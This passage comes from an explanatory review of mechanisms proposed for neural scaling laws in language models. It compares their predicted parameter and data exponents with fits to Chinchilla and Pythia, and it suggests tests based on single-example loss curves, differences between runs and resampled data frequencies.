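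$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}, \qquad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as long, however common or rare the features in the data are.

Liu fitted the exponents freely to about 200 of the lowest losses in the recovered Chinchilla data. The results were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, which is a proxy for training time when a model sees each token once. The width and depth exponents agree with the theory. The data exponent is slightly below the predicted 1/3, but data and weighted training time are only roughly proportional.

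Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, investigated which softmax is responsible for the power law. Attention heads also use softmax, to set how much weight each position gets. In toy models, a softmax in the middle of the network slowed learning in the same way as one at the output. In Pythia, the scores of some attention heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3 late in training, while those of the output layer did not, so attention is the more likely bottleneck.

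In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue for a more general hypothesis, that current language models share one set of exponents and that the data and architectural details change only the coefficients. Their freely fitted exponents for training time in four Pythia models ranged from 0.31 to 0.37, whereas Michaud and colleagues had found 0.037 to 0.06 for training steps in the same family. Liu and Gore subtracted an estimated final loss for each model and weighted time by the learning rate, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the fitting method can change the exponent sixfold, the exponent is poor evidence for any theory.

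*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta and colleagues, February 2026) offers a rival explanation, predicting the data exponent from measurable properties of language. Liu and Gore report the predicted range as 0.14 to 0.19 and say that it agrees with early training, before the loss begins to fall more steeply. They suggest that statistics of the data may set the exponent while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that softmax may set it once the predictions become sharply peaked.

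### The exponents side by side

| Mechanism | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over circuits (Quantization Model) | $a$ | $a/(1+a)$ |
| Smooth approximation | $4/d$ or more | Similar |
| Modes of a linear model | $a$ | $a$ |
| Percolation | 1, or 0.387 if capacity follows width | 0.5 |
| Averaged subnetworks | 1/3 | None derived |
| Interference, layer averaging and softmax | 1/3 | 1/3 |
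| Statistics of language | None given | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Measured: Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The combination of interference, averaging and softmax comes close to both measurements without an adjustable exponent. But a linear model with $a = 0.36$ or smooth approximation with $d = 11$ would fit about as well. The basic Quantization Model fits worst among the mechanisms with an adjustable constant, although its predicted exponents were also wrong on parity tasks whose loss really was a sum over separate parts. Choosing between these mechanisms requires measurements other than the slope of the total loss.

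### Curves for single examples

The mechanisms differ in how gradually each part of the loss falls. The table shows how many times longer training must run for one part to drop from 90% to 10% of its initial loss.

| Part of the loss | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Two-part circuit with a starting product of 0.0001 | 1.6 times |
| One mode of a linear model | 22 times |
| One input in an idealised softmax model | About 4,300 times |

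Loss on a token that depended on several modes would fall even more gradually. Brill's model gives an intermediate result. The network begins to approximate a cluster at a definite size, but the approximation then improves smoothly, so even a token that depends on one cluster might show no obvious jump.

Most of the Pythia curves for single tokens were gradual, which is consistent with all of these mechanisms. A sharp drop that recurred in repeated runs would help more in telling them apart, and induction heads produce such a drop. Neither a linear model nor the growth of softmax scores explains it, but these two mechanisms could still explain most of the loss if circuits learned abruptly account for only a small part of the total.

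### Differences between runs

We can't tell averaging over circuits from averaging over subnetworks by the spread of the total loss. In Liu and Tegmark's theory, $1/L$ is a sum with one term per subnetwork, or "ticket", so the relative spread falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tickets, as it does for $n$ independent circuits. Jordan found that a linear model with a single best solution has almost no spread between seeds.

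Comparing runs on particular examples is a better way to tell these explanations apart. If runs have learned different circuits, one run should succeed on a group of related examples where another fails. The runs should differ slightly on nearly all examples if each one averages many estimates of the same quantities. In Pythia, the time at which a run learns to repeat sequences varies randomly, which fits the first pattern, but this is evidence about one ability and not about most of the loss.

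Liu and Tegmark's comparison of widths suggests another test, which is to average the predictions of two language models and compare the result with a single model of twice the width. If models learn circuits in order of usefulness, two small models would have learned mostly the same ones, so combining them should add little. If wider models do better because they average more independent estimates, the two small models together should do about as well as the larger one.

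### Changing the data

The mechanisms' predictions differ most clearly when the frequencies in the data change. Suppose researchers resample the training and test text so that use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.68}$ instead of $k^{-1.34}$. The Quantization Model predicts that the parameter exponent doubles from 0.34 to 0.68 and the data exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Under smooth approximation, neither exponent changes unless the resampling alters the dimension of the data. If Liu and Gore are right, both exponents stay near 1/3 and only the coefficients change.

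Existing experiments give mixed evidence. The exponents in the parity experiments changed with the frequencies, though not by the predicted amounts. Neumann and Gros also changed an exponent in Connect Four by altering how often positions occurred after training. Bahri and colleagues merged image categories and found no effect on the exponent, but merging changed the labels and left the frequency of each image the same, so it does not test the same prediction.

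For text, only a large shift would be detectable, because a lower loss floor can compensate for a smaller exponent, as in Xu and colleagues' fits. Training on artificial text with a known floor would remove that ambiguity, but it would not test real language.
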